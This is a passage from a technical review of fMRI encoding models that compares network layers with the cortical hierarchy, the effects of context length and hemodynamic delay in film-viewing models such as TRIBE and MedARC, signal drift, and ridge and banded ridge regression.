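Early layers often predict sensory areas best, while late layers best predict areas further along. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) was an influential early report of this pattern, showing that successively deeper layers of an image network best predicted voxels in successive visual areas. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the visual system is a hierarchy whose later areas process more complex features.

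Raugel and colleagues measured this pattern with a number they call the spatial score. They used DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and fMRI recordings from eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. For each brain location, they computed encoding scores for 22 layers and noted the depth $k^*$ of the best-scoring layer, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. They also measured the straight-line distance $d^*$, in millimetres, from that location to the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. The spatial score is the correlation between $k^*$ and $d^*$.

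The correlation was 0.38, so distance accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the best layer. The tendency is real but loose. Part of the looseness may come from using distance, which the researchers call a coarse stand-in for a region's place in the hierarchy. Errors in picking the best layer would also weaken the correlation.

In an untrained DINOv3 the spatial score is negative, meaning that the deepest layers tend to predict the early visual areas best. The usual order appears only as the network learns, so the order of the layers alone doesn't produce the match. But Raugel and colleagues tested only one family of networks, and only on still images.

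Other researchers have found similar gradients. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of scene perception, early visual parcels peaked in the shallowest layers and prefrontal regions in deeper ones. In *Reason to Play* (2026), which used fMRI from 21 people playing games and features from seven large reasoning models, visual regions peaked at early-to-middle layers, and frontal and parietal regions at later ones. However, the researchers standardised the scores within each region, so the results show where each peak lies but not how much higher it is than the scores at neighbouring layers.

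The gradient is also less clear within individual areas. In *Neural encoding with affine feature response transforms* (2025), a study of recordings from macaque visual cortex, the preferred layer of AlexNet deepened from V1 to V4, a later visual area. But each area's preferred layer was the best one for only about half of the models fitted there, and the rest were spread over other layers.

### Evidence against a strict hierarchy

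Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, found that the match between layers and visual areas tended to be weaker in networks that recognised objects more accurately, which suggests that the match doesn't reflect something basic about good vision. They compared 29 image networks with five stages of visual cortex, and for each network computed a rank correlation between the order of its layers and the order of the visual areas that matched them. AlexNet scored 0.42 and the much more accurate ResNet-152 only 0.14, while predicting one person's voxels from another's gave 0.59. Across the networks, the score correlated at −0.73 with object recognition accuracy.

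The likely reason is that ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's activations forward past later steps, so its deep layers still contain the kind of information that early visual areas respond to. Transformers such as V-JEPA 2 and Llama also have skip connections, so a layer's number is probably a poor guide to its content in them too, though Nonaka and colleagues did not test transformers.

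St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, asked whether accurate prediction needs a hierarchy. They trained networks directly on fMRI responses to photographs. One version used a single chain of layers to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. The other had a separate branch for each area, trained independently. The two predicted almost equally well, and neither had a clear advantage in control analyses that equalised their size.

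In the single chain, the share of the prediction that depended on the bottom half of the layers followed the familiar pattern, falling from about 60 per cent in V1 to about 30 per cent in V4. In the branched version, that share was roughly 75 per cent in V1 to V3 and rose to more than 90 per cent in V4.

St-Yves and colleagues attribute the match between later visual areas and deeper layers to how much of the image each covers. Neurons in later visual areas respond to larger regions of the visual field, and so do units in deeper layers, because each layer combines neighbouring positions from the one before. In a network with a single chain of layers, only the deep layers cover large regions, so a voxel that responds to a large region will match a deep layer whether or not it also depends on more processing steps. The match is therefore weak evidence that the areas form a chain of processing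 steps. The brain may still have such a chain, since damage to V1 greatly reduces activity in later areas. The researchers point out that their branched network, taken as anatomy, would wrongly predict no effect.

A harder test is to feed brain data into the network. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, learned a linear mapping from activity in a brain region to activations in a layer of VGG-16, an object-recognition network. For new images, they replaced the layer's activations with the mapped brain activity and ran the remaining layers. If the region corresponds to the layer, the network should still classify the object correctly. In two fMRI datasets, every visual region, even V1, worked best when connected to a late layer.

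One proposed explanation is that later areas send information about objects back to earlier ones. Most of V1's activity still follows simple image features, which an ordinary encoding model picks up, but a small part also reflects what the object is. Recordings from monkeys supported the idea of feedback, since information about object category seemed to pass from a later area to V4 before it passed the other way.

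fMRI may be too crude to supply the fine detail that an early layer needs. Sexton and Love respond that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to stand in for the layer, and they show that VGG-16 tends to remove added noise as processing continues rather than amplify it. Their defence is reasonable, but a sharper recording of V1 might still drive an early layer better.

### Why the middle layers of language models often win

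The last layers of a language model are the best at predicting the next word, which is what the model is trained to do, but the middle layers usually predict brain responses better. López-Cardona and colleagues found this in most of the studies they reviewed, though the best layer varies between models. In one comparison, it was about three-quarters of the way through OPT models and much earlier in LLaMA models.

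Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, showed that within a language model, the representations best at predicting future words are worse models of the brain than others. This counts against the popular theory that language models match the brain because both constantly predict upcoming words. Antonello and Huth argue that the models succeed because they capture a wide range of linguistic features, some of which the brain also uses. On this view, the last layers keep only the features that help pick the next word.

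Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, compared each layer's encoding score with its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its activations vary. They used fMRI from three people who had listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. In the six language models, the layer that best predicted the fMRI responses lay 40 to 70 per cent of the way through. Across layers, the encoding score correlated with intrinsic dimension at 0.88 and with next-word prediction error at −0.63. When both measures were in one statistical model, which also included the speech networks, prediction error explained nothing further in the fMRI data. For the speech networks, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and encoding score was much weaker, at 0.40, and it vanished in the smaller version of WavLM.

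Cheng and colleagues read a high intrinsic dimension as a sign that the layer has built abstract features of meaning. Another possibility is that such a layer predicts better only because it gives the regression more independent directions to use. Two details favour the first reading. The researchers measured dimension on unrelated text rather than on the podcasts, and when they fine-tuned models to predict the brain, both the dimension and the semantic content of the activations rose. But they didn't test whether raising the dimension alone would raise the brain score. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues in which the apparent advantage of larger language models shrank or reversed after a comparison with untrained models of the same size, so the number of features can itself affect the score. A later section covers a mathematical account of how the spread of a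 network's activations affects its score.

The advantage of middle layers is small for film. Llama's best layer on *Friends*, layer 11 of 28, fits the pattern, but it beats layer 23 by less than 0.01. The difference is probably larger in language regions than in the average over all parcels.

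## Hemodynamic delay and context windows

After choosing a layer, researchers must also choose which moments of the film to use when predicting each brain image. The BOLD signal lags several seconds behind the film, and a region sensitive to the plot may still respond to something a character said minutes earlier.

Suppose a character finishes a joke at 10:01 and the task is to predict the brain image at 10:06, when the response to the joke is near its peak. The model can use information from earlier moments in three places. The first is the input to the frozen network. TRIBE computes its text features for the punchline from the 1,024 words before it, so they can reflect how the joke was set up. The second is the set of delays in the regression, which lets the model use features from 10:01 to predict the image at 10:06. The third is a temporal encoder, a network trained on the brain data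 that combines features from many moments before making a prediction.

*VIBE* (Schad, Dixit and colleagues, 2025), the runner-up in the Algonauts challenge, made extensive use of two of these places. It passed the features through a transformer, a network that can combine information from every moment in its input, which here was a whole film clip of about ten minutes. The table compares three of the top four entries.

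| Entry | Input to the frozen networks | Temporal stage fitted to brain data |
|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 4 s of video, 60 s of sound, 1,024 words | Transformer over 100 TRs (149 s) |
| VIBE | 6 s of video, 10 s of sound, the clip's full transcript | Transformer over the whole clip |
| MedARC | 1.5 s of video or sound, 20 s for the multimodal networks, the full transcript | Filter over 45 TRs (67 s) |

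The time spans covered by the stages add up. If MedARC's filter is centred on the current TR, it reaches 33 seconds back, and the multimodal features there already reflect the preceding 20 seconds, so film from 53 seconds ago can influence the prediction. One stage can also compensate for a shorter time span in another. Scotti and Tripathy point out that Eren and colleagues extracted features from isolated TRs and used recurrent networks trained on the brain data to link moments, while MedARC relied on longer clips. The two entries scored within 0.001 of each other.

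### Modelling the blood response

The time course of the BOLD signal after a brief burst of neural activity is called the hemodynamic response function. Many fMRI analyses assume a standard shape $h(d)$ for it, where $d$ is the delay. In the weighted sum from the first section, this assumption replaces the separate weights for each delay with a single weight per feature:

$$w_{v,j,d} = \beta_{v,j}\, h(d)$$

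Using a fixed hemodynamic response function assumes the same delay in every voxel. Huth and colleagues instead used a finite impulse response model, which fits a separate weight to each delayed copy of a feature. This allows the delay to vary between voxels but requires many more weights.

MedARC's filter is a compromise. The model first reduces each network's activations to 192 numbers per TR, $z_k(t)$, and then applies a separate filter $g_k$ to each of them. For one network, the prediction is

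$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{192} b_{v,k} \sum_{d=-22}^{22} g_{k,d}\; z_k(t-d)$$

All parcels share the same filters, so a parcel can have its own delay only through its weights $b_{v,k}$, which mix the 192 filtered series. But sharing also allows longer filters without adding weights per parcel.

For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues shifted the recordings by five seconds, so that the model predicts a stretch of fMRI from the stretch of film that began and ended five seconds earlier. The transformer then only has to learn differences from that delay.

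Schad and colleagues tried to build the hemodynamic response into VIBE, either by smoothing the final predictions with a standard response function or by adding a filter whose shape the model could learn. Both changes lowered the score, and the team concluded that the standard response is too inflexible. Scotti and Tripathy report the same experience at MedARC. These results are little evidence about the blood response itself, because VIBE's transformer can already learn a delay from the data. An extra filter on its output may have blurred predictions that were already delayed correctly.

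### Why a 67-second filter beats a 13-second one

Torrico Villanueva and colleagues refitted the MedARC model with filters of different widths, keeping everything else the same.

| Filter width | *Friends* season 6 | *Hidden Figures* | *Life* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| 9 TRs (13 s) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.177 |
| 17 TRs (25 s) | 0.291 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| 45 TRs (67 s) | 0.304 | 0.252 | 0.192 |
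| 65 TRs (97 s) | 0.303 | 0.251 | 0.192 |

Even without a filter to account for the delay, the model scores 0.200 on *Friends*. Films change slowly, so the faces and the room on screen now were mostly there five seconds ago.

About four-fifths of the gain on *Friends* comes with the first 9 TRs, as expected from the delay of the blood response. A centred filter of 9 TRs reaches only six seconds into the past, and the blood response lasts longer than that, so it probably also explains some of the gain from 9 to 17 TRs. The further 0.013 gained from 17 to 45 TRs is harder to explain this way, because a filter of 17 TRs already reaches twelve seconds back. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues note that 45 TRs, or 67 seconds, is much longer than the typical hemodynamic response and suggest that gathering features over a long context helps prediction.

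In their other tests, sharing one filter across all 192 series lowered the score on *Friends* only from 0.304 to 0.302. If the long filter served mainly to retain dialogue for a minute while letting pictures fade within seconds, using one time course for all of a network's features should have lowered the score more. A filter restricted to positive weights scored 0.299, so the model hardly needs negative weights. A positive filter shared by every feature is a delayed, weighted average, so smoothing is at least as natural an explanation as memory.

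The levelling-off at 45 TRs is also weak evidence that the useful context ends there. The team trained on sequences of 64 TRs, so a filter of 65 TRs had little additional film to use.

d'Ascoli and colleagues compared TRIBE v2, a transformer that receives 100 seconds of features, with a linear model whose filter spans 9 TRs. Part of the transformer's advantage may therefore come from its longer window rather than its more complex processing. In MedARC's test, widening a linear model's filter from 9 to 45 TRs raised its score on *Friends* by about 8 per cent.

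### Cortical timescales

The idea that some brain regions combine information over longer periods than others is older than these models. A region's temporal receptive window is the stretch of past input that can affect its current response. Hasson and colleagues mapped these windows in 2008 by cutting films into pieces and shuffling them. Regions with short windows respond in much the same way to the shuffled pieces, while the responses of regions with long windows depend on the order of the pieces. Early sensory areas have short windows, and association areas, which combine information from several senses and from memory, have long ones.

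Language models let researchers vary context without shuffling the stimulus. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity* (2023) trained separate versions of the language model GPT-2 on windows of 5, 15 and 45 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is more careful than cutting the input to an ordinary model, which would then have to process shorter texts than it was trained on. Even the 5-token version showed effects of context when compared with a model that represents each word on its own, with peaks that included the supramarginal gyri and the posterior cingulate cortex.

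*Probing Brain Context-Sensitivity with Masked-Attention Generation* (2023) instead limited how far back a language model's attention could reach, and looked for the window length beyond which a region's score stopped changing. The longest windows were around the temporo-parietal junction and in superior frontal and medial regions, which overlap with the default mode network. The published version of *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity* places this network last in a hierarchy of timescales, where it combines information over paragraphs and narrative events.

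Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, found that the best context length differed between listening and speaking. They scanned eight Japanese speakers, each talking with an experimenter for about three hours, and computed features from the preceding 1 to 32 seconds of conversation. Averaged over the cortex, accuracy rose with context length and then fell. What a participant heard explained the most additional variance with contexts of 16 to 32 seconds, whereas what the participant said did so with 1 to 4 seconds. Since both sets of features came from the same language model and regression, an artefact that favours long windows can't explain the difference.

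Blank and Fedorenko questioned in 2020 whether there is a gradient within the language areas, reporting no evidence that temporal receptive windows differ among them.

### Longer film clips

Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with films in *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*. For the four Courtois NeuroMod participants, they fitted a regression for each voxel on *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street* and tested it on *Life*, averaging responses across the two viewings to reduce noise. The networks received clips of 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 24 seconds, with a new clip starting every TR. Two of the networks were multimodal language models, Qwen2.5-Omni (which MedARC also used) and DATE (a version of a related model adapted to long videos). Two others, VideoMAE and TimeSformer, received only video. The regression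 used five delays, covering about 7.5 seconds.

The measure is the encoding score divided by an estimate of how well the other three participants' brain activity predicts the same voxel. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this ratio rose from 0.67 with 3-second clips to 0.943 with 24-second clips, and for DATE from 0.67 to 0.894. For the video-only networks, it rose from 0.58 to 0.62. Qwen's lead over the video-only networks was statistically significant from 6 seconds on, but not at 3 seconds.

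The 41 per cent rise for Qwen needs correcting because it compares results from two different ways of sampling frames. The study's appendix lists a ratio of 0.667 at 3 seconds under one and 0.943 at 24 seconds under the other. When the sampling scheme is held constant, the rise is 33 per cent under one scheme and 48 per cent under the other. Under both schemes, the ratio is also slightly higher at 18 seconds than at 24, although the study describes the increase as monotonic.

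Oota and colleagues then found the clip length that gave each voxel its highest ratio. This was most often 6 seconds in the posterior temporal lobe, 12 seconds in the anterior temporal lobe, and 18 to 24 seconds in the posterior cingulate cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. The pattern broadly matches the hierarchy that Hasson and colleagues found, but voxels in the angular gyrus tended to have their highest ratio at either 6 seconds or the longest clips. Hardly any region had its highest ratios at 9 seconds, which is odd if the best length changes gradually across the cortex.

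Accuracy varied much less with clip length in MedARC's experiment. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues fitted models on *Hidden Figures* and the first season of *Friends* with clips of 10 to 40 seconds. Each cell gives the score on *Friends* season 6, then on *Life*.

| Network | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.243 / 0.140 | 0.243 / 0.143 | 0.247 / 0.148 | 0.247 / 0.152 |
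| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.246 / 0.154 | 0.232 / 0.150 | 0.252 / 0.152 | 0.253 / 0.151 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.222 / 0.095 | 0.233 / 0.139 | 0.204 / 0.090 | 0.205 / 0.089 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.216 / 0.093 | 0.208 / 0.096 | 0.208 / 0.094 | 0.208 / 0.095 |

The smaller Qwen gains 8 per cent on *Life* between 10 and 40 seconds and almost nothing on *Friends*. The larger one dips at 20 seconds and recovers at 30. No account of brain timescales would predict this, so differences of about 0.01 are probably noise. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 peaks at 20 seconds, and its peak on *Life* is too large to dismiss as noise, but the larger version doesn't peak there. The team had also chosen each network's layer beforehand, probably with 20-second clips, which would favour that length.

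### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments used Qwen2.5-Omni and tested on *Life*. Their results disagree partly because they tested different ranges of clip lengths. In the Oota experiment, 40–50% of Qwen's gain comes between clip lengths of 3 and 9 seconds, and MedARC tested no clips shorter than 10 seconds.

The regressions also differ. MedARC's filter can combine features over 67 seconds, so a longer clip adds less new information. The five delays in the Oota experiment cover only 7.5 seconds, so nearly all information about earlier parts of the film must come from the clip. A large gain from longer clips may therefore mean only that the regression had no other source for that information.

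The studies also pooled tokens differently. MedARC averaged only the current TR's tokens, so earlier film could change the activations but didn't enter the average. Oota and colleagues averaged over all tokens. Successive 24-second clips share 94 per cent of their film, against about half for 3-second clips, so a longer clip also makes the features change more slowly from one TR to the next. Their experiment therefore varies context and smoothness together. The results for video-only networks are evidence against smoothness as the whole explanation, because these networks barely improved with the same overlapping clips and averaging. A more direct control would be to average the 3-second features over 24 seconds of film and see how much of the gain appears.

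The prompts matter even more. Oota and colleagues gave the multimodal networks an instruction with each clip, such as to summarise what happens or describe a character's motivation, and recorded the activations while the network generated its answer. The prompt raised Qwen's ratio by 0.069 at 3 seconds and by 0.226 at 18 seconds. This implies a ratio without a prompt of about 0.6 at 3 seconds and about 0.7 at 18, so most of the rise with clip length depends on the prompt. An instruction to summarise 18 seconds of film should produce activations that reflect the gist of those 18 seconds, and these apparently predict responses in association regions well. That result is more about the length of film worth summarising than about how long a region retains its input. The video-only networks received no prompt, so their flat curve is a less clean comparison. Removing sound lowered Qwen's ratio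 by 0.056 at 3 seconds and by 0.129 at 24.

Finally, Oota and colleagues divided their encoding scores by an estimate that is small in many voxels. They kept every voxel where the estimate was at least 0.05, and it reached at most about 0.4. In a voxel at the lower limit, a gain of 0.01 in the encoding score raises the ratio by 0.2. A ratio of 0.943 also does not mean that the features predict almost as well as other people's brains can. On *Life*, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues' model that predicted one participant from the others beat their film-based model across the brain, even though the film-based model used five networks and far more fitting data.

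### Longer transcripts

Much longer contexts seem to help with dialogue. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a version of TRIBE on text alone and varied how many preceding words Llama received. The score rose up to 1,024 words, several minutes of dialogue, without levelling off. They take this as confirmation that TRIBE captures meaning over spans much longer than a sentence. Schad and colleagues likewise got better predictions by giving their language model the full transcript instead of a sliding window around the current TR. Most of the improvement was in the default mode network, as expected if that network integrates narrative over long timescales.

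Tikochinski, Goldstein and Meiri came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (2025). They used fMRI from 219 people listening to stories, and language models predicted the responses well only with windows of up to a few dozen words. They propose that the brain keeps a running summary of older context and updates it as words arrive, whereas a language model processes the whole window in parallel. A model that combined a short window with such a summary predicted responses in higher-order regions better.

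The two results may be compatible, because a long transcript can help a film model for reasons other than memory. TRIBE's text-only version receives no pictures, but with a few hundred words of dialogue, Llama's activations can reflect who is probably talking and in what situation, which the viewer can see on the screen. A podcast has no pictures, so its transcript leaves out much less. If this explanation is right, the gain from long transcripts should shrink once the model includes video features. Testing this would require the same comparison with the full version of TRIBE.

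Llama's activations may also reflect how far into the recording a scene is, because the number of earlier words in the model's context grows from zero until it reaches the limit several minutes in. A longer limit makes this period last longer.

### Film that the viewer has not yet seen

Some models predict better when they can also use film from after the moment being predicted. Removing the causal mask that blocked information from later TRs in VIBE's transformer raised the score by about 0.002. Eren and colleagues' recurrent networks run in both directions, and TRIBE's sound features can include up to a minute of later sound. MedARC's standard filter scored 0.304 on *Friends*, compared with 0.301 for a filter that used only past features. The difference was 0.008 on *Hidden Figures* and zero on *Life*.

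Schad and colleagues relate their gain to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly anticipates its input, though they add that so small a gain suggests limits to what the brain predicts. Even this modest reading is doubtful. When a viewer hears the set-up of a joke and anticipates the laugh, the set-up drives the anticipation, so a model with good enough features of the earlier film could predict the response without the later film. If later film does help, this may only mean that the features of the earlier film are incomplete.

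There is also a more ordinary explanation, which doesn't require the brain to anticipate anything. A shot usually lasts longer than one TR, so the next few seconds of film carry information about the current TR. If the features for a TR are noisy, for instance because an actor has turned away for a moment, features from the following TRs help correct them. A gain of 0.002 is also small next to the 0.011 to 0.012 that VIBE gained from averaging 20 copies of the model trained from different random starting points.

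### Smoothness and slow drift

The gains from long windows leave at least two explanations that have nothing to do with memory for the story. One is smoothness. The BOLD signal changes slowly, so features that change slowly match its pace better, whatever they represent. They also match it by chance more often. Suppose that a voxel's signal has nothing to do with a feature, and that successive values correlate at $a$ in the signal and at $b$ in the feature, fading geometrically over longer gaps. Over $N$ brain images, the correlation between the two then varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly

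$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}}$$

*Life* has about 2,000 images. If $a$ is 0.8, a quick feature with $b = 0.5$ gives a spread of 0.034 and a slow one with $b = 0.95$ gives 0.060. Averaged over many voxels, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so this wouldn't produce the rise in Oota and colleagues' average. It could affect their map of preferred clip lengths, where each voxel is assigned the clip length with the highest ratio. In voxels that respond weakly to the film, the slowest features are the most likely to score high by chance, which biases the map towards long clips. Averaging over the four participants before choosing the clip length reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

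The other explanation is drift, the slow rise or fall of an fMRI signal over minutes that comes from the scanner and the participant's body rather than the film. An encoding model receives only the film, so it can predict drift only if something in its input correlates with it, such as position in the recording. If a parcel's signal tends to fall during the first minutes of every run, any feature that marks those minutes will predict the fall. A long window makes this easier because it reaches back far enough to include the start of the recording. Testing on a new film does not rule this out, because new recordings drift too.

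d'Ascoli and colleagues ran into this problem with TRIBE v2. In datasets with strong drifts, notably the silent videos of Wen and colleagues and a set of recordings of people listening to podcasts, the model's long window allowed it to exploit them, which raised its scores in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. The team then detrended the recordings, meaning that they removed the slow component before fitting. Scores dropped significantly, but the team considers the lower ones a better guide to how useful the model is.

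A common way to detrend is to fit a set of slow waves to each voxel and subtract them, as *Dynadiff* (2025) did in a study that reconstructs images from fMRI:

$$y(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} a_k \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(2t+1)}{2N}\right) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the run and $\varepsilon(t)$ is the remaining signal for the encoding model to predict. For a 15-minute run, $K = 14$ removes fluctuations with periods longer than about two minutes. Standardising each run to the same mean and variance, as the TRIBE team did for the Algonauts data, does not remove the drift.

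According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, the Algonauts 2025 data were released without detrending, and at least one other team, in *A Multimodal Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Cross-Subject Prediction of Brain Responses* (2025), used the recordings as released. Slow signal drift is most likely to affect the results that depend on the longest context: TRIBE's accuracy, which rises with context up to 1,024 words, VIBE's use of full transcripts and, to a lesser degree, MedARC's 67-second filter. It is unknown how much drift contributed to these results, because d'Ascoli and colleagues saw the problem most clearly in other datasets. Drift has less room to affect the experiment by Oota and colleagues, whose clips reach back only about half a minute, including the delays.

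Detrending can remove real responses to slow changes in a film. If the mood darkens over ten minutes and a region's activity follows, the slow waves used for detrending absorb that response along with the drift. A gain in accuracy that remains after detrending is therefore good evidence that the film itself matters over that period, but a gain that disappears could have come from drift or from a real response to a slow story. Repeated viewings don't fully separate the two, since drift tied to position in the run would recur. Showing the same scenes at different positions in a run would separate them, because the response to the story should move with the scenes while the drift should stay in place.

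## Fitting the map from features to brain responses

Once researchers have chosen the features and time window, they have a table with one row per brain image and one column per feature at each delay. They then need a rule that predicts, from each row, the response of every voxel or parcel. The standard rule is ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. Several of the strongest film models instead use networks with millions of trainable weights. The choice affects both the encoding score and what researchers can infer from it about the frozen network.

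### Ridge regression

Write $X$ for the table of features, $y$ for one voxel's signal and $w$ for its weights. Ordinary regression picks the weights with the smallest squared error. To keep it from fitting noise, ridge regression adds a cost for large weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w\rVert^2$$

This has an exact solution, in which $I$ is the identity matrix:

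$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The penalty does not affect all features equally. Any table of features can be rewritten as a set of directions, which are mixtures of features that vary independently of one another over the film. Let $s_i^2$ be the total squared variation along direction $i$, which is its variance times the number of images. Ridge regression gives that direction the weight from ordinary regression, multiplied by

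$$\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\alpha}$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 10$ and that two directions have variation 90 and 1. The first keeps $90/100 = 0.90$ of its weight and the second keeps $1/11 = 0.09$. The penalty shrinks the second weight more because noise disturbs an unpenalised weight more when its direction varies little. Without the penalty, the noise variance of the second weight would be 90 times that of the first.

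Ridge regression's shrinkage harms the fit for voxels that respond to something that varies little. In *Friends*, a high-variance direction might separate crowded scenes from quiet ones, and a low-variance one might track where an actor is looking. If a voxel responds only to gaze, ridge regression removes most of the weight on the gaze direction but keeps nearly all of any weight the crowd direction gained by chance. Lowering $\alpha$ would restore the gaze weight but also let in noise from every other low-variance direction. More film helps because the total variation along each direction grows with the number of images. With ten times as much film and the same $\alpha$, the crowd and gaze directions would keep 0.99 and 0.50 of their weights.

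Researchers choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation. They fit the model with many values, typically spaced over several powers of ten, and keep the value that best predicts recordings left out of the fit. Each voxel can have its own $\alpha$. *Fractional ridge regression* (2020) found that voxels with more accurate models need a smaller penalty. In one voxel where the model explained only 4 per cent of the variance, the best penalty shrank the overall size of the weights to 15 per cent of its unpenalised value.

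Ridge regression also takes little compute. The most demanding step, inverting $X^\top X + \alpha I$, depends only on the film and not on the brain data, so one inversion serves every voxel with the same $\alpha$. *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) used 69,202 brain images (about 29 hours of recording) and 16,384 features.

### Banded ridge regression

Models that predict responses to films usually combine several feature sets, such as video, sound and text. Ridge regression applies one penalty to all of them, though the best penalty is rarely the same for each. Rescaling every feature to the same variance doesn't solve this. If a set contains a thousand near-copies of one feature, the direction they share has about a thousand times the variance of a single feature, so the penalty barely shrinks its contribution. The same penalty would shrink the contribution of a small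 set of distinct features much more, whatever the brain responses were.

Banded ridge regression gives each feature set $b$ its own penalty:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \Big\lVert y - \sum_b X_b w_b\Big\rVert^2 + \sum_b \alpha_b \lVert w_b\rVert^2$$

*Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) fit the model by dividing each feature set by the square root of its penalty, $\sqrt{\alpha_b}$, and then running ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Choosing the penalties is therefore equivalent to choosing the scale of each feature set. A very large $\alpha_b$ shrinks a set's weights almost to zero, effectively removing it from that voxel's model.

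This matters for films because their features occur together. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, describe an earlier analysis that used motion energy and WordNet labels to predict responses to film. The labels alone significantly predicted responses in early visual areas, which could have suggested that these areas represent the meaning of objects. A joint banded model dropped the labels in early visual areas and motion energy in areas that respond to object categories, but kept both in the areas between. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial, teaches the method with the same two feature sets. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* also used banded ridge regression with these feature sets, partly to compensate for their unequal sizes.

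Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tested the method with 22 feature sets on responses to short films, using 3,572 brain images for fitting and 807 for testing. The banded model predicted responses better than a model that used only the best feature set for each voxel, and the advantage was largest in voxels that the models predicted well.

The same selection can be misleading. In simulations where one of two redundant feature sets was strictly better, banded ridge regression kept that set and dropped the other. When the sets were identical, how it divided the credit between them depended on details such as the starting point of the search. Huang and colleagues used this method in their study of young viewers, which may be one reason the social measures made no significant contribution there.

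With 18 candidate penalties for each feature set, trying every combination would take 324 fits for two sets and about $4\times10^{27}$ for 22, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues used random search and gradient descent instead. The search can also choose poor penalties. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) notes that a feature set may improve predictions on the validation data but worsen them on the test data, and corrects for this before comparing models.

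### TRIBE

TRIBE replaces the regression with a transformer trained on the brain data. Its input is the 3,072 numbers (1,024 per modality) that remain for each half second after the compression described earlier. The model adds a code for the position in time and another for the participant, then passes a window of 100 TRs through eight transformer layers. In every layer, each half second can use information from all the others in the window, with weights that depend on the content of both moments. A filter, by contrast, always gives a moment five seconds ago the same weight.

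All participants share the same transformer. Its output is averaged to one list of 3,072 numbers per TR. Each participant has their own linear layer, which maps that list to predictions for the 1,000 parcels and has about three million weights.

During training, d'Ascoli and colleagues also replace modalities with zeros at random. By default, each modality has a 20 per cent chance of being zeroed, and at least one is always kept. The model therefore learns to predict from pictures alone, or from sound and text without pictures, which prepares it for silent films and podcasts. Unlike ridge regression, TRIBE has no explicit penalty on its weights. To limit overfitting, the team stops training when the score on validation recordings stops improving, and averages the weights from the last several passes through the data.

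### MedARC's linear model

Torrico Villanueva and colleagues used a linear map. The model reduces each frozen network's activations to 192 numbers per TR, applies the temporal filters described in the previous section, and adds up the results from the five networks. Two linear layers, one shared by the four participants and one specific to each participant, then predict the parcels' responses, and the model sums the two predictions.

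A chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the model has the same form as the equation in the first section. Unlike ridge regression, it shares weights across parcels. A separate regression on 2,048 Llama features at 45 delays would need 92,160 weights for each parcel. MedARC's model has 3.5 million weights in total for all five networks, 1,000 parcels and four people, and it trains in under two minutes on one graphics processor.

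Compressing further, from 192 numbers per TR to 32, lowered the score on season 6 of *Friends* only from 0.304 to 0.298. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the predictable activity across the cortex varies in a small number of ways. But the score is an average over parcels, so a few exceptions with unusual responses would barely change it.

### MultiFlow

The same scene produces different BOLD signals on different viewings, even in the same person. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible responses. Bui and colleagues built MultiFlow to predict the whole distribution of responses, using flow matching, a method from image generation.

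In training, the method draws a random starting point $z_0$ and connects it to a measured response $y$ by a straight line:

$$z_t = t\,y + (1-t)\,z_0, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

A network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the film features, and learns to predict $y - z_0$, the direction from the starting point to the response. To make a prediction for new film, the model draws a starting point and follows the learned directions in 30 small steps to reach a possible response. Different starting points lead to different responses. Standard flow matching starts from pure noise, whereas MultiFlow starts from noise centred on a rough guess, which it computes from the film with a filter about as long as the blood response.

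Bui and colleagues average five such responses before scoring. The average of many draws is close to what an ordinary regression is trained to predict, so modelling the spread does not by itself raise the score. They suggest that the method helps by reducing overfitting. MultiFlow's score was 34 per cent lower on the six out-of-distribution films than on season 7, compared with 51 per cent lower for a control with the same architecture trained with squared error.

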